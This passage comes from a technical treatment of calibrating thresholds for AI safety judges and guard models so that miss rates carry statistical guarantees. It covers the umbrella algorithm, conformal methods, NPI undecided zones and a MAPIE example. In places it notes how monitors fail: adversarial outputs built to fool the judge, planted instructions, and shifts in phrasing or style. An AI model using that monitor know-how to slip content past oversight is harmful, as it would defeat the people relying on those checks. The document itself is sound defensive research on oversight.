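Suppose an operator has 100 unsafe calibration outputs and wants a miss rate of at most 5%. The table shows how the result depends on how many of those outputs the threshold lets through.

| Unsafe calibration outputs passed | Rank k of the threshold | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | Average true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 62% | 5.9% |
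| 4 | 96 | 44% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 97 | 26% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 98 | 12% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 99 | 4% | 2.0% |
| 0 | 100 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The naive rule lets 5 of the 100 through, which is a miss rate of 5% in the calibration set, but its true miss rate exceeds the limit in about 62% of calibration draws. A guarantee that only has to hold on average allows 4, which still leaves any one operator with a 44% chance of exceeding the limit. The umbrella algorithm with δ at 5% allows 1.

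Tong and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 examples of the class whose error they limited to 5%. The naive rule exceeded that limit in about half of the data sets, and choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation did no better. Reading the threshold off an ROC curve drawn from separate test data exceeded it in about 30%. The umbrella algorithm kept violations to the 5% of data sets it allows.

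If the scores follow the two bell curves, an operator who knew q would block 36% of safe outputs. With only 100 unsafe examples, the umbrella rule would typically block about 55%. With 1,000 unsafe examples, the rule lets 38 of them through and typically blocks about 41% of safe outputs. More examples let the operator set the threshold closer to q and block fewer safe outputs with the same guarantee.

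Whether an average guarantee is good enough depends on how many thresholds someone is responsible for. A company that recalibrates every week or runs hundreds of judges can expect its high and low miss rates to even out. An operator who sets one threshold and leaves it in place for a year has no other thresholds to offset a high miss rate, so the high-probability guarantee is the relevant one.

### How many unsafe examples the guarantee needs

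The strictest threshold the algorithm can choose is the highest score in the calibration set, which lets none of the calibration outputs through. With k = n, the sum has just one term, (1 − α)^n, and this must be at most δ. The minimum number of unsafe examples is therefore

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For the average guarantee, the expected miss rate of the strictest threshold is 1/(n + 1), so the minimum is 1/α − 1.

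| Limit on the miss rate (α) | δ = 10% | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | Average guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 9 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 19 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 999 |

With δ at 5%, the minimum is close to 3/α. (Tong and colleagues also give 59 for α and δ of 5%, but their text swaps the figures 45 and 29.)

With only the minimum number of unsafe examples, the threshold is fragile because a single example sets it. If one unsafe output scores 0.99, or a labeller marks a safe output as unsafe, the judge will block almost everything. With α and δ both at 5%, the operator needs 93 unsafe examples before the rule can let one of them through, 124 for two and 181 for four.

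If 1% of a chatbot's outputs are unsafe, people have to label about 5,900 randomly chosen outputs to find 59 unsafe ones, and 29,900 to find 299. Labelling only the outputs that the judge rates as risky would take less work, but it would leave out the unsafe outputs with high safety scores, which determine the threshold. Unsafe outputs written by a test team are also easier to collect, but the guarantee then covers only material like theirs. A judge's results can differ greatly between kinds of material, as Llama Guard 3's did between curated violations and planted instructions.

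A threshold can be set with fewer examples by assuming a shape for the data. Tong, Xia and colleagues describe a lung cancer data set with 31 cases of mesothelioma, about half of what the umbrella algorithm needs for α and δ of 5%. Their alternative assumes that the features of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread. It estimates the threshold from the fitted curves and has no minimum sample size. This is risky for a safety judge because the threshold depends on the highest-scoring few per cent of unsafe outputs, and a small sample contains too few of these to check that the curve fits there.

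### Conformal methods

In its basic form, conformal prediction gives each new output a set of plausible labels that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee is an average over safe and unsafe outputs together, so it has the same weakness as a limit on pooled error.

Label-conditional conformal prediction avoids this by calibrating each label on its own examples. To decide whether "unsafe" is a plausible label for a new output, the operator compares it only with the n unsafe calibration outputs and calculates

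p = (1 + number of unsafe calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The judge passes the output if p is at most α. An unsafe output is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 unsafe scores, so it passes with probability at most α. With 100 unsafe calibration outputs and α at 5%, an output passes if no more than 4 of them score as high as it does. This is the rule that lets 4 through in the table above.

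Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the idea from yes-or-no errors to any bounded loss that cannot rise as the threshold gets stricter. For instance, if a judge screens a long report passage by passage, the loss could be the fraction of harmful passages that it lets through. If the largest possible loss is B, the method picks the most lenient threshold for which

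(sum of the calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

In effect, the operator assumes that the next output will incur the worst possible loss. To bound the miss rate, the operator applies the method only to unsafe outputs and counts each miss as a loss of 1, which again lets 4 out of 100 unsafe outputs through.

The proof compares the real threshold with a hypothetical one that the operator could choose if they could already see the next unsafe output. The hypothetical threshold is the most lenient one whose average loss over all n + 1 outputs is at most α. By exchangeability, the new output is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss under this threshold is at most α. The real threshold is at least as strict, because the operator assumed the worst about the output they could not see. A stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the limit holds for the real threshold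 too.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, where the loss is the fraction of a polyp's pixels that the model misses. With a limit of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. In an object-recognition test with 4,000 calibration images, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

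Smaller data sets give less consistent results. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) describes a method that removes doubtful claims from a model's answer until the rest is probably true. Over 1,000 random splits, the share of fully correct answers averaged very close to the target, but its standard deviation was about 9 percentage points.

### Clopper–Pearson limits

An operator who already has a threshold can use the Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, to calculate an exact upper confidence limit on its miss rate. If the judge misses m of n unsafe outputs, the limit is the miss rate at which the probability of m or fewer misses is δ. When there are no misses, the limit is 1 − δ^(1/n).

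For 100 unsafe outputs and δ at 5%, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the miss rate is 3.0% after no misses, 4.7% after one, 6.2% after two and 10.2% after five. If α is 5%, the threshold can therefore allow one miss but not two, which matches the umbrella algorithm's result. In general, the umbrella algorithm picks the most lenient threshold whose Clopper–Pearson limit is at most α.

A small test can't establish that a judge's miss rate is very low. In the comparison by Eiras and colleagues, WildGuard missed one of the 50 unsafe outputs, a miss rate of 2%, but the method puts the upper limit on its true miss rate at 9.1%. If it had caught all 50, the upper limit would still have been 5.8%.

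A Clopper–Pearson limit is valid for a threshold fixed in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best-looking one normally requires a correction for the number tried, because each is another chance to look good by luck. The umbrella algorithm needs no such correction. All the thresholds that are too lenient lie below q, so the algorithm fails only if it chooses a threshold below q. Whether it does depends only on the number of calibration scores below q.

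### Error rates that rise and fall with the threshold

This argument works because raising the threshold can never increase the miss rate. The number of unsafe outputs in the denominator stays fixed, and the number that pass cannot rise. The unsafe share of passes can increase, however, because a stricter threshold removes both safe and unsafe outputs from its denominator. In this invented example, an operator tries four thresholds on 40 unsafe and 460 safe outputs.

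| Pass threshold | Unsafe outputs passed | Safe outputs passed | Miss rate | Unsafe share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 8 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 98 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 194 | 15% | 3% |
| 0.60 | 20 | 380 | 50% | 5% |

Two of the unsafe outputs have very high scores, perhaps because an attacker wrote them to fool the judge. At the strictest threshold, they make up a fifth of the outputs that pass. If a judge has an undecided zone, changing that zone can also raise or lower the selective miss rate, because it changes which unsafe outputs count toward the rate.

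Conformal risk control's guarantee fails for errors like these because its proof relies on stricter thresholds being safer. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to the maximum B, however low the limit α. They suggest replacing each output's loss at a given threshold with its highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but it works well only if the loss is already nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same replacement to the average loss curve. That gives a lower curve, but the threshold is then chosen by comparing the curve directly with α, without the finite-sample correction. In the example above, applying the replacement to the unsafe share would raise it to 20% at every threshold, so the operator would have to reject the threshold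 of 0.90, where the real share is 2%.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes another approach. It splits the original proof into two parts, showing that monotone losses make the threshold-setting procedure stable and that this stability controls the risk. A guarantee can therefore also hold for losses that are not monotone, if the procedure is stable for some other reason.

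Learn then Test, a framework by Angelopoulos, Bates, Candès, Jordan and Lei, does not need monotone errors. The operator fixes a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, then tests, for each one, the hypothesis that its error rate is above α. If the error rate is the unsafe share of passes, and E of the N calibration outputs that pass a threshold are unsafe, the p-value is the probability that a binomial variable with N trials and success probability α is at most E. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is acceptable, and the operator deploys the most lenient threshold that passes its test.

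An operator who tests several thresholds needs to guard against a bad one passing by luck. The Bonferroni correction does this by testing each threshold at δ divided by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing instead tests each threshold at the full δ, in an order the operator chose beforehand, and stops at the first failure. It can approve a bad threshold only if it approves the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. Jung and colleagues' method for human agreement uses fixed-sequence testing.

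Fixed-sequence testing suits the miss rate well, because every test uses all n unsafe outputs. It is harder to use for the unsafe share of passes, because the strictest thresholds pass very few outputs. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, calculates that when the limit and δ are both 10%, a single test can approve a threshold only if at least 22 calibration outputs pass, all of them correct. A Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds raises that minimum to 51. If a fixed sequence starts with a threshold that fewer than 22 outputs pass, it will therefore fail on the first test and stop.

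### Applications to language models

In *FactTest*, Nie, Hou and colleagues (2025) apply the Neyman–Pearson approach to hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes present as fact. They test whether a model can answer a given question correctly, and they limit the probability of classifying a hallucination as truthful. This probability is equivalent to the miss rate for unsafe outputs, and the limit holds with high probability. They also prove that the opposite error stays low under mild conditions, and they extend the method to covariate shift, where the mix of questions changes after calibration.

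In question-answering tests, letting models decline questions they could not answer improved accuracy by more than 40%. Nie, Hou and colleagues state that FactTest works with any number of labelled examples. But the minimum sample sizes above still matter for any threshold set from ranked scores. With too few hallucinated examples, such a threshold can meet the limit only by rejecting every answer.

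*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) instead bounds the share of passed outputs that are unsafe. The paper uses "aligned" for any property the user wants an output to have, such as agreement with a doctor's report. Its method chooses which outputs in a new batch to trust, and guarantees that the expected share of bad outputs among those chosen is at most α. Statisticians call this expected share the false discovery rate, and the general technique conformal selection.

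The method first trains a predictor of whether an output is good, then uses separate calibration outputs to give each new output a p-value:

p = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (number of calibration outputs + 1).

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sets the cutoff for the p-values. Suppose there are 99 calibration outputs and 50 new ones, and α is 10%. If 3 bad calibration outputs score above some threshold, the p-value there is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04, so the operator should expect up to 50 × 0.04 = 2 bad new outputs above it. If 20 new outputs score that high, the estimated bad share is 2/20, or 10%, and the operator can trust all 20. The procedure uses the most lenient threshold at which this estimate is at most α.

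Gui and colleagues tested this on trivia questions, counting an answer as good if its wording was close enough to a reference answer. At a 5% limit, the method identified about half of the good answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. They compared it with accepting any answer that the model rated more than 95% likely to be right. The models were overconfident, so this approach exceeded the limit, and it also found fewer good answers. For automatically written chest X-ray reports, the method also stayed within its limits but identified fewer of the good reports. A few hundred labelled examples were enough in both tests, including the 70% used to train the predictor.

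Balaji studied how such guarantees perform when labels are scarce. Seven small open models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, attempted school mathematics problems, and several kinds of judge scored their reasoning. Balaji had 67 to 158 calibration problems for each model and aimed to limit the share of accepted solutions that were wrong, with δ at 10%.

The standard method, which combines Clopper–Pearson limits with a Bonferroni correction, often approved no threshold. When the limit was three quarters of a model's overall error rate, it approved a threshold in only 10% of calibration draws on average, and the judges accepted 5% of solutions. Balaji's alternative, a form of Learn then Test, fixes the thresholds from training data and tests them in order, starting where enough solutions pass for a test to succeed. It approved a threshold in 28% of draws, and the judges accepted 16% of solutions.

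Conformal selection also performed poorly because it needs examples of bad outputs, and six of the seven calibration sets contained only 6 to 24 wrong solutions. With 25 wrong solutions and a 10% limit, Balaji's version of the method has to accept at least 38.5% of the new solutions at once or none. Limiting the miss rate would have been difficult for the same reason. A 5% limit with δ at 10% requires 45 wrong solutions, and only the least accurate model made that many mistakes.

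If a method rarely approves a threshold, the thresholds it does approve can be bad more often than δ. This is because a calibration draw with no approved threshold counts as a success under the guarantee, since no bad threshold is approved. If the method approves a threshold in a share P of draws, the chance that an approved threshold is bad can be as high as δ/P. In one of Balaji's simulations, the standard method approved a threshold in 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those thresholds exceeded the limit, even though the failure rate over all draws was at most 0.3%. Most of the excesses were small, typically 4–12% above the target. The umbrella algorithm avoids this problem because whether it can set a threshold depends only on n, α and δ. With enough unsafe examples it always sets one, and the chance that this threshold is bad is at most δ.

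Balaji also tested what happens when conditions change after calibration. One test applied thresholds set on the mathematics problems to other reasoning tasks, in 72 combinations of model, task and judge. The error among accepted solutions exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder than the target and in none of the 27 where it was easier. In another test, each model produced up to 32 solutions per problem and submitted only the one the judge scored highest. For one model and judge, the error among accepted solutions rose from 87% of the limit to 152%. Recalibrating on solutions selected in the same way restored the guarantee, but in three of the four main cases the judges then accepted at most 0.5% of solutions.

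## Adding an undecided zone with two thresholds

A judge with one threshold has to pass or block every output, even one whose score is about as common among safe outputs as among unsafe ones. In the earlier example, safe and unsafe scores form two bell curves with centres two standard deviations apart, and no single threshold keeps both errors at 10%. A threshold of 1.28 misses 10% of unsafe outputs but blocks 24% of safe ones. Lowering it to 0.72 reduces the share of safe outputs blocked to 10% but raises the miss rate to 24%.

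The judge can meet both limits if it escalates outputs that score between 0.72 and 1.28 to a person. It then passes 10% of unsafe outputs, blocks 10% of safe ones, and escalates about 14% of each.

An operator can set these two thresholds separately. The umbrella algorithm finds the pass threshold from unsafe calibration outputs. Running it on safe calibration outputs, with the order of the scores reversed, gives the block threshold. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) studies this kind of rule, with a separate error limit for each class and an ambiguous region where both labels remain plausible. If the judge separates the classes well, the block threshold can be above the pass threshold. Any single threshold between the two then meets both limits, and no outputs need to be escalated.

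Many judges, including the one in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, abstain when their uncertainty exceeds a single limit, instead of using two separate thresholds. If the judge's score is a probability and its uncertainty is highest at 50%, this amounts to two thresholds at equal distances from 50%. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) shows that a zone centred on 50% is best for limiting pooled error. Limiting the two errors separately requires thresholds that can move independently.

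### Judges that leave one decision to people

A judge needs two thresholds only if it approves some outputs and rejects others without human review. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes two kinds of content moderation where one threshold is enough. When users have reported a post, the model either removes it or sends it to a moderator. For new posts, which are much more numerous, the model either lets a post through or sends it for review.

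A safety judge that only passes or escalates outputs cannot falsely block any, so the operator can use the umbrella algorithm's threshold unchanged. The limit should apply to the ordinary miss rate. The selective miss rate is useless here because it counts only the unsafe outputs the judge decides, and this judge escalates every unsafe output it doesn't pass. The rate is therefore 100% at any threshold that passes any unsafe outputs.

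Letting the judge block outputs, instead of only passing or escalating them, may save little human review when unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose 1% of outputs are unsafe, the scores follow the two bell curves, and the miss rate must stay at 5%. A judge that only passes or escalates sends 37% of outputs to human reviewers. If it can also block outputs, and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones, the share sent to reviewers falls to 31%, but almost nine in ten of the blocked outputs are safe.

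In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) built a guard that executes an AI agent's proposed action, asks the user about it or refuses it. The guard refuses whenever "refuse" is the most probable of the three answers. Otherwise, it compares the probabilities of "execute" and "ask" using a threshold that the operator can move without retraining. Moving the threshold trades needless questions against actions executed without a necessary confirmation, but does not change how readily the guard refuses.

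"Ask" also has a different meaning in this system. In Chen and colleagues' data, some actions are labeled as needing confirmation because whether they are acceptable depends on what the user wants, so asking is the correct answer. In a two-threshold rule, every output is either safe or unsafe, and the judge escalates because it cannot tell which.

### An undecided zone in a working filter

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) compared one threshold with two on Jev, an AI judge that returns a probability for a question the developer writes, in this case whether a prompt is harmful. With a single threshold at 0.50, the system answered 2.4% of 720 harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of 250 harmless ones.

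The version with two thresholds passed prompts that scored below 0.30 and blocked those at 0.90 or above. For prompts in between, a small language model wrote a reply, and Jev checked the reply instead of the prompt. The system answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones, making one of these errors less often than the single-threshold version and the other more often.

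The second check added little. It covered 79 replies and blocked 7 of the 36 written for harmful prompts and 6 of the 43 written for harmless ones. Some replies to harmful prompts were harmless, so letting one through was not always a mistake. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari retuned the single threshold to refuse as many harmless prompts as the two-threshold system did, the two-threshold system had only a modest advantage, which did not appear consistently on held-out data. An undecided zone helps only if the reviewer, human or machine, is better than the judge at these borderline cases. The thresholds also came with no guarantee about either type of error.

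### Limiting both selective errors

Rava and Gang provide such a guarantee. Their method, Neyman–Pearson classification with indecisions (NPI), takes a limit for each selective error rate and tries to escalate as little as possible:

minimise P(escalate) subject to P(pass | unsafe, decided) ≤ α₁ and P(block | safe, decided) ≤ α₂.

These limits are stricter than limits on the ordinary rates. With thresholds at 0.72 and 1.28, the judge in the opening example passes 10% of unsafe outputs but decides only 86% of them, so its selective miss rate is 10/86, or 11.6%. To bring both selective rates down to 10%, the operator has to widen the undecided zone to 0.60–1.40, which escalates 19.4% of outputs.

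If the operator knew the distributions of safe and unsafe outputs, the best rule would again use the likelihood ratio f_safe(x)/f_unsafe(x). It would pass outputs with a ratio above an upper cutoff, block those below a lower cutoff and escalate the rest.

The proof starts with any other rule that meets the limits and rearranges its decisions. Suppose it passes 60% of all outputs and blocks 20%. The operator could instead pass the 60% with the highest ratios and block the 20% with the lowest, which leaves the abstention rate at 20%. Within each class, this change never reduces correct decisions or adds wrong ones. Neither selective error rate can rise, so no rule does better than the best rule with two cutoffs.

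In practice the judge's score takes the place of the ratio, and the operator has to find the two thresholds from calibration data.

### Testing a pair of thresholds

NPI considers every pair of thresholds that would treat the calibration outputs differently. For each pair, it counts the decisions on unsafe calibration outputs: e wrong ones, which are passes, and k correct ones, which are blocks. Escalated outputs don't count. It then calculates

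B(e, k) = (1/α) ∫₀^α (r/α)^e ((1 − r)/(1 − α))^k dr.

The expression inside the integral is a likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the counts would be if the true error rate were r than if it were α. The integral averages this ratio over all values of r below α, so a large B is evidence that the true rate is within the limit.

Suppose the limit is 10% and a pair of thresholds decides 50 of the unsafe calibration outputs. B is about 38 if all 50 decisions are correct, 6.6 if one is wrong and 2.3 if two are wrong. NPI does the same calculation for safe outputs, where an error means blocking the output. A pair is acceptable only if B exceeds a critical value c in both classes.

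### Why no correction for many pairs is needed

Hundreds of calibration outputs give many thousands of threshold pairs, and a bad pair could look good by chance. *Learn then Test* (2021) guards against this by correcting for the number of candidates or testing them in a fixed order. NPI requires neither, because the same random sequence limits how good every bad pair can look.

The argument begins with a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability α. Suppose someone flips it repeatedly and recalculates B after each flip, starting from B = 1. For any given r, an error multiplies the likelihood ratio by r/α and a correct decision multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − α). The average multiplier is

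α × (r/α) + (1 − α) × (1 − r)/(1 − α) = 1.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. Ville's inequality (1939) shows that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 has at most a 1/c chance of ever exceeding c. NPI can use a lower critical value than this inequality gives because it calculates the exact chance that B crosses c within n flips, where n is the number of calibration outputs in the class.

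The proof then connects the coin to the calibration data. For the unsafe class with α = 10%, two scans move inwards from the ends of the score scale, and the bottom scan passes through the population of unsafe outputs nine times as fast as the top scan. They meet at the score that exactly 10% of unsafe outputs exceed. Each calibration output is marked 1 if the top scan reaches it and 0 if the bottom scan does. These marks, listed in the order the outputs are reached, behave exactly like flips of the biased coin.

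A pair whose true selective miss rate is above 10% passes too many unsafe outputs at the top for the number it blocks at the bottom, so the inward search reaches every output the pair blocks before any that it escalates. Suppose the pair decides m outputs, k of them correctly. The k blocked outputs must then be among the first m in the list, and each has a mark of 0. At most m − k of those m marks can therefore be 1, and m − k is the number of errors the pair made.

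So a bad pair always has at least as many errors as the coin sequence after the same number of decisions, and its B can be no higher. If any bad pair is accepted, the coin sequence must have crossed c. NPI sets c to make that crossing unlikely, so accepting even one bad pair is also unlikely. The coin sequence is used only in the proof, so the operator never has to construct it.

### Combining the acceptable pairs

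NPI takes the highest block threshold and the lowest pass threshold among all acceptable pairs. Suppose one acceptable pair blocks scores up to 0.20 and passes those above 0.90, while another blocks up to 0.10 and passes above 0.70. The combined rule blocks up to 0.20 and passes above 0.70, so it decides every output that either pair would decide.

The combined rule is also acceptable. It passes the same unsafe outputs as the pair with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.70 and blocks at least as many, so the evidence about misses is at least as strong. It wrongly blocks the same safe outputs as the pair with thresholds of 0.20 and 0.90 and correctly passes at least as many, so the evidence about wrongful blocks is at least as strong too.

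If the highest block threshold is above the lowest pass threshold, the rule uses the lowest pass threshold for both, and the undecided zone disappears. If no pair of thresholds is acceptable, the judge escalates everything.

### The joint guarantee

Both selective error rates of the deployed rule are within their limits with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration draw. By default, NPI divides δ equally between the classes. When δ is 5%, each class has an allowed failure probability of 2.53%, because two independent checks that each succeed 97.47% of the time both succeed 95% of the time.

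The guarantee holds for any judge, however poor its scores, but a poor judge will escalate more. The operator must choose the judge and both limits before looking at the calibration results. The proof does not cover calibrating five judges and keeping the one that escalates least, because that would be another selection from the same data.

NPI also needs a minimum number of calibration outputs from each class. With δ at 5%, it needs at least 72 safe and 72 unsafe outputs for error limits of 5%, or 366 of each for limits of 1%. The umbrella algorithm, which limits only misses, needs at least 59 unsafe outputs for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. These minimums are enough only if the judge separates the calibration outputs almost perfectly.

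### When the traffic changes

The guarantee still holds if unsafe outputs become more or less common after calibration, because each selective error rate concerns only one class. For the same reason, an operator can calibrate on 500 safe and 500 unsafe outputs even if only 1% of traffic is unsafe, provided the 500 unsafe outputs are a random sample of those the judge will evaluate.

The amount of human review depends on the share of outputs that are unsafe. A judge that escalates 40% of unsafe outputs and 10% of safe ones escalates 10.3% of all outputs when 1% are unsafe, and 16% when 20% are unsafe. Whatever the share, the combined rule escalates no more outputs than any other acceptable pair.

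The guarantee fails if the unsafe outputs change, for example when attackers find a new way to phrase requests. Even a change of style, as when Eiras and colleagues rewrote outputs as stories, could make it fail if the thresholds were set on ordinary prose.

The guarantee can also fail when only the mix of unsafe material shifts. In an invented example, a judge reaches a decision on insults and hacking instructions equally often, with a selective miss rate of 2% for insults and 30% for hacking instructions. If hacking instructions make up a tenth of the unsafe calibration outputs and insults the rest, the overall rate is 4.8%, but it rises to 16% if the hacking share later grows to half. An operator who expects such shifts could calibrate each kind separately, but would need enough examples of each.

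### How much NPI leaves undecided

Rava and Gang compared NPI with two versions of Learn then Test. One tests pairs in a fixed order learned from training data, and the other uses Holm's method, a refinement of the Bonferroni correction. All three methods were allowed to fail up to 5% of the time, and both selective errors had the same limit.

| Test | Both limits | NPI undecided | Fixed sequence undecided | Holm undecided |
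|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, 2 standard deviations apart | 10% | 42.2% | 42.6% | 69.2% |
| Bell curves, 3 standard deviations apart | 10% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| Rings, offset 1.0 | 10% | 20.1% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| Rings, offset 1.2 | 10% | 12.9% | 35.8% | 93.2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 25% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 30% | 35.5% | 42.8% | 40.9% |
| Credit-card default | 20% | 58.7% | 100% | 64.2% |
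| Credit-card default | 30% | 13.5% | 100% | 20.1% |

The bell-curve simulation had 500 calibration examples per class and 5,000 repetitions. At two standard deviations, the ideal rule leaves 19.4% undecided, as calculated above. NPI left more than twice that share undecided. The fitted score ranked the cases almost exactly as the ideal rule would, so nearly all of the difference comes from having to prove the limits from a finite sample. Under some conditions on the score distributions, this excess is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the smaller class's size, so four times as many examples of that class would about halve it.

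In the ring simulation, the two classes are points in rings around the same centre. Each method had only 100 calibration examples per class. At an offset of 1.0 the rings touch but do not overlap, so an ideal rule could decide every case. But the learned score was imperfect, and the testing order learned from it was unreliable. Fixed-sequence testing, unlike NPI, depends on that order, and it often hit a failure early and stopped before reaching pairs that would have passed.

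COMPAS is a tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. Rava and Gang used records of 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida, and split them at random 1,000 times, with 4,000 people for calibration each time. With both limits at 20%, NPI left 95.8% of cases undecided on average, and in 570 of the 1,000 splits it decided none. Such low coverage can come from a score that separates the two groups poorly or from too little calibration data, and these results do not show how much each contributed.

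With limits of 10%, NPI left 99.94% of cases undecided on the credit-card data, even though each split had 10,000 calibration cases. The fixed sequence failed on its first candidate pair in every split. The flexible models behind the score overfitted their training data, which made that pair look better than it was.

### Tuning on observed errors

Rava and Gang also tested an algorithm from Ndaoud and colleagues, which looks for the smallest undecided zone that keeps both observed error rates within their limits on the calibration set. Ndaoud and colleagues describe it as empirical calibration only, with no guarantee for new cases. It left fewer cases undecided than NPI, but at least one true error rate exceeded its limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of the bell-curve runs, depending on how far apart the classes were, and in 35.5% to 72.9% of the ring runs.

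This is the two-sided version of the naive rule's failure. The algorithm tends to select thresholds whose observed errors are just inside the limits, so the true errors are often just outside, and with two limits it can exceed either one.

NPI broke at least one limit in no more than 0.50% of bell-curve runs and 0.54% of ring runs, far below the 5% it allows. It is this conservative partly because its proof covers many pairs it never selects. A less conservative test might leave fewer cases undecided and still stay within the 5%.

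These experiments used standard statistical models, not AI judges, to score simulated points, defendants and bank customers. The guarantee would also apply to a judge's safety scores, but the share of outputs left undecided could be very large if the judge separates safe from unsafe outputs poorly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) tested a guard on 125 ambiguous or adversarial agent actions. The guard could avoid missing any dangerous action only with a false-alarm rate of about 100%, so the policy with the lowest total loss under the study's assumptions was to escalate almost everything.

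### The MAPIE example

MAPIE, an open-source Python library, includes an example of a two-threshold judge called *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*. The example uses questions from HaluEval, a data set that pairs each correct answer with a hallucinated one. The code generates random scores, mostly high for hallucinated answers and mostly low for correct ones, instead of using a language model to judge them. Users are meant to replace these scores with a real judge's.

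The score is a probability of hallucination, so the judge passes answers below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one. The example sets three requirements, to be met with 90% confidence:

- at least 85% of the answers it passes are correct;
- at least 80% of the answers it flags are hallucinated;
- it abstains on at most 20% of answers.

The code tests a small grid of threshold pairs using Learn then Test. Three pairs qualify, and it chooses the one with the least abstention, 0.40 and 0.50. On test data, 92.3% of passed answers were correct, 88.0% of flagged answers were hallucinated, and the judge abstained on 7.7%. Choosing by the observed calibration results alone would have put both thresholds at 0.40. This would have removed abstention, but only 81.6% of flagged answers would have been hallucinated, barely above the 80% requirement.

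The first requirement limits the unsafe share of passes to 15%, but it does not limit the miss rate. The formulas that generate the scores imply a low miss rate of 6.4%, but the requirements don't guarantee it.

Unlike the rates that NPI limits, the share of passed answers that are unsafe also depends on the mix of answers being judged. Half of the answers in the example are hallucinated. If 80% were hallucinated and the judge stayed the same, about 25% of the answers it passed would be hallucinated. If only 1% were hallucinated, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

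An operator can change which error the code limits, because MAPIE's *Risk Control* documentation says the library accepts any error rate defined as the share of cases meeting one condition among those meeting another. To limit the selective miss rate, the operator would use the share of passed answers among the hallucinated answers that the judge decided, and could add a similar limit for false blocks. This would work much like the Holm version of Learn then Test in Rava and Gang's experiments, because MAPIE also uses Holm's method by default to correct for the number of threshold pairs. A short list of candidate pairs therefore keeps the correction small, but it may leave out the pair that would have escalated the fewest answers.

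## What a strict limit on misses costs in abstention

A limit on the miss rate fixes the pass threshold, and the judge must then block every safe output that scores below it or escalate it to a person. The main drawback of a strict limit is the number of safe outputs held back this way.

### How the cost grows

The two bell curves from the earlier examples, with unsafe scores centred at 0 and safe ones at 2, show how quickly this cost rises. For a limit α, the operator sets the threshold at z, the score that a share α of unsafe outputs exceed. The share of safe outputs held back is then

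Φ(z − d),

where d is the distance between the means and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With α at 5%, z is 1.64, and Φ(1.64 − 2) is 36%. The table repeats the calculation for judges that separate the classes better.

| Limit on the miss rate | Safe outputs held back, means 2 apart | Means 3 apart | Means 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 36% | 9% | 0.9% |
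| 1% | 63% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 54% | 18% |

The areas under the three ROC curves are 0.92, 0.98 and 0.998. At a 5% limit on misses, the small increase from 0.92 to 0.98 cuts the safe outputs held back by three quarters. *What Can Be Enforced?* therefore recommends stating a judge's target as a pair of error rates, such as 5% misses with at most 10% false blocks. For bell curves, that target requires means at least 2.93 standard deviations apart. Three of the judges in that study had areas of about 0.81 but visibly different ROC curves, so the area alone would not show which of them holds back the fewest safe outputs at a given limit.

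Each additional miss avoided requires more abstentions than the last. Suppose a service produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them unsafe. Its judge's mean scores for safe and unsafe outputs are 2 standard deviations apart, and it abstains by escalating every output it doesn't pass.

| Limit on the miss rate | Expected misses | Outputs escalated | Extra reviews per extra unsafe output caught |
|---|---|---|---|
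| 10% | 10 | 2,429 | 27 |
| 5% | 5 | 3,671 | 250 |
| 1% | 1 | 6,315 | 660 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 8,636 | 2,600 |

Avoiding each additional miss requires more abstentions as the limit tightens, because scores near a strict threshold are much more common among safe outputs than among unsafe ones. A score of 1.28 is 1.8 times as common among safe outputs as among unsafe ones. The ratio is 14 at a score of 2.33 and 65 at 3.09.

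### The floor under a limit on pooled error

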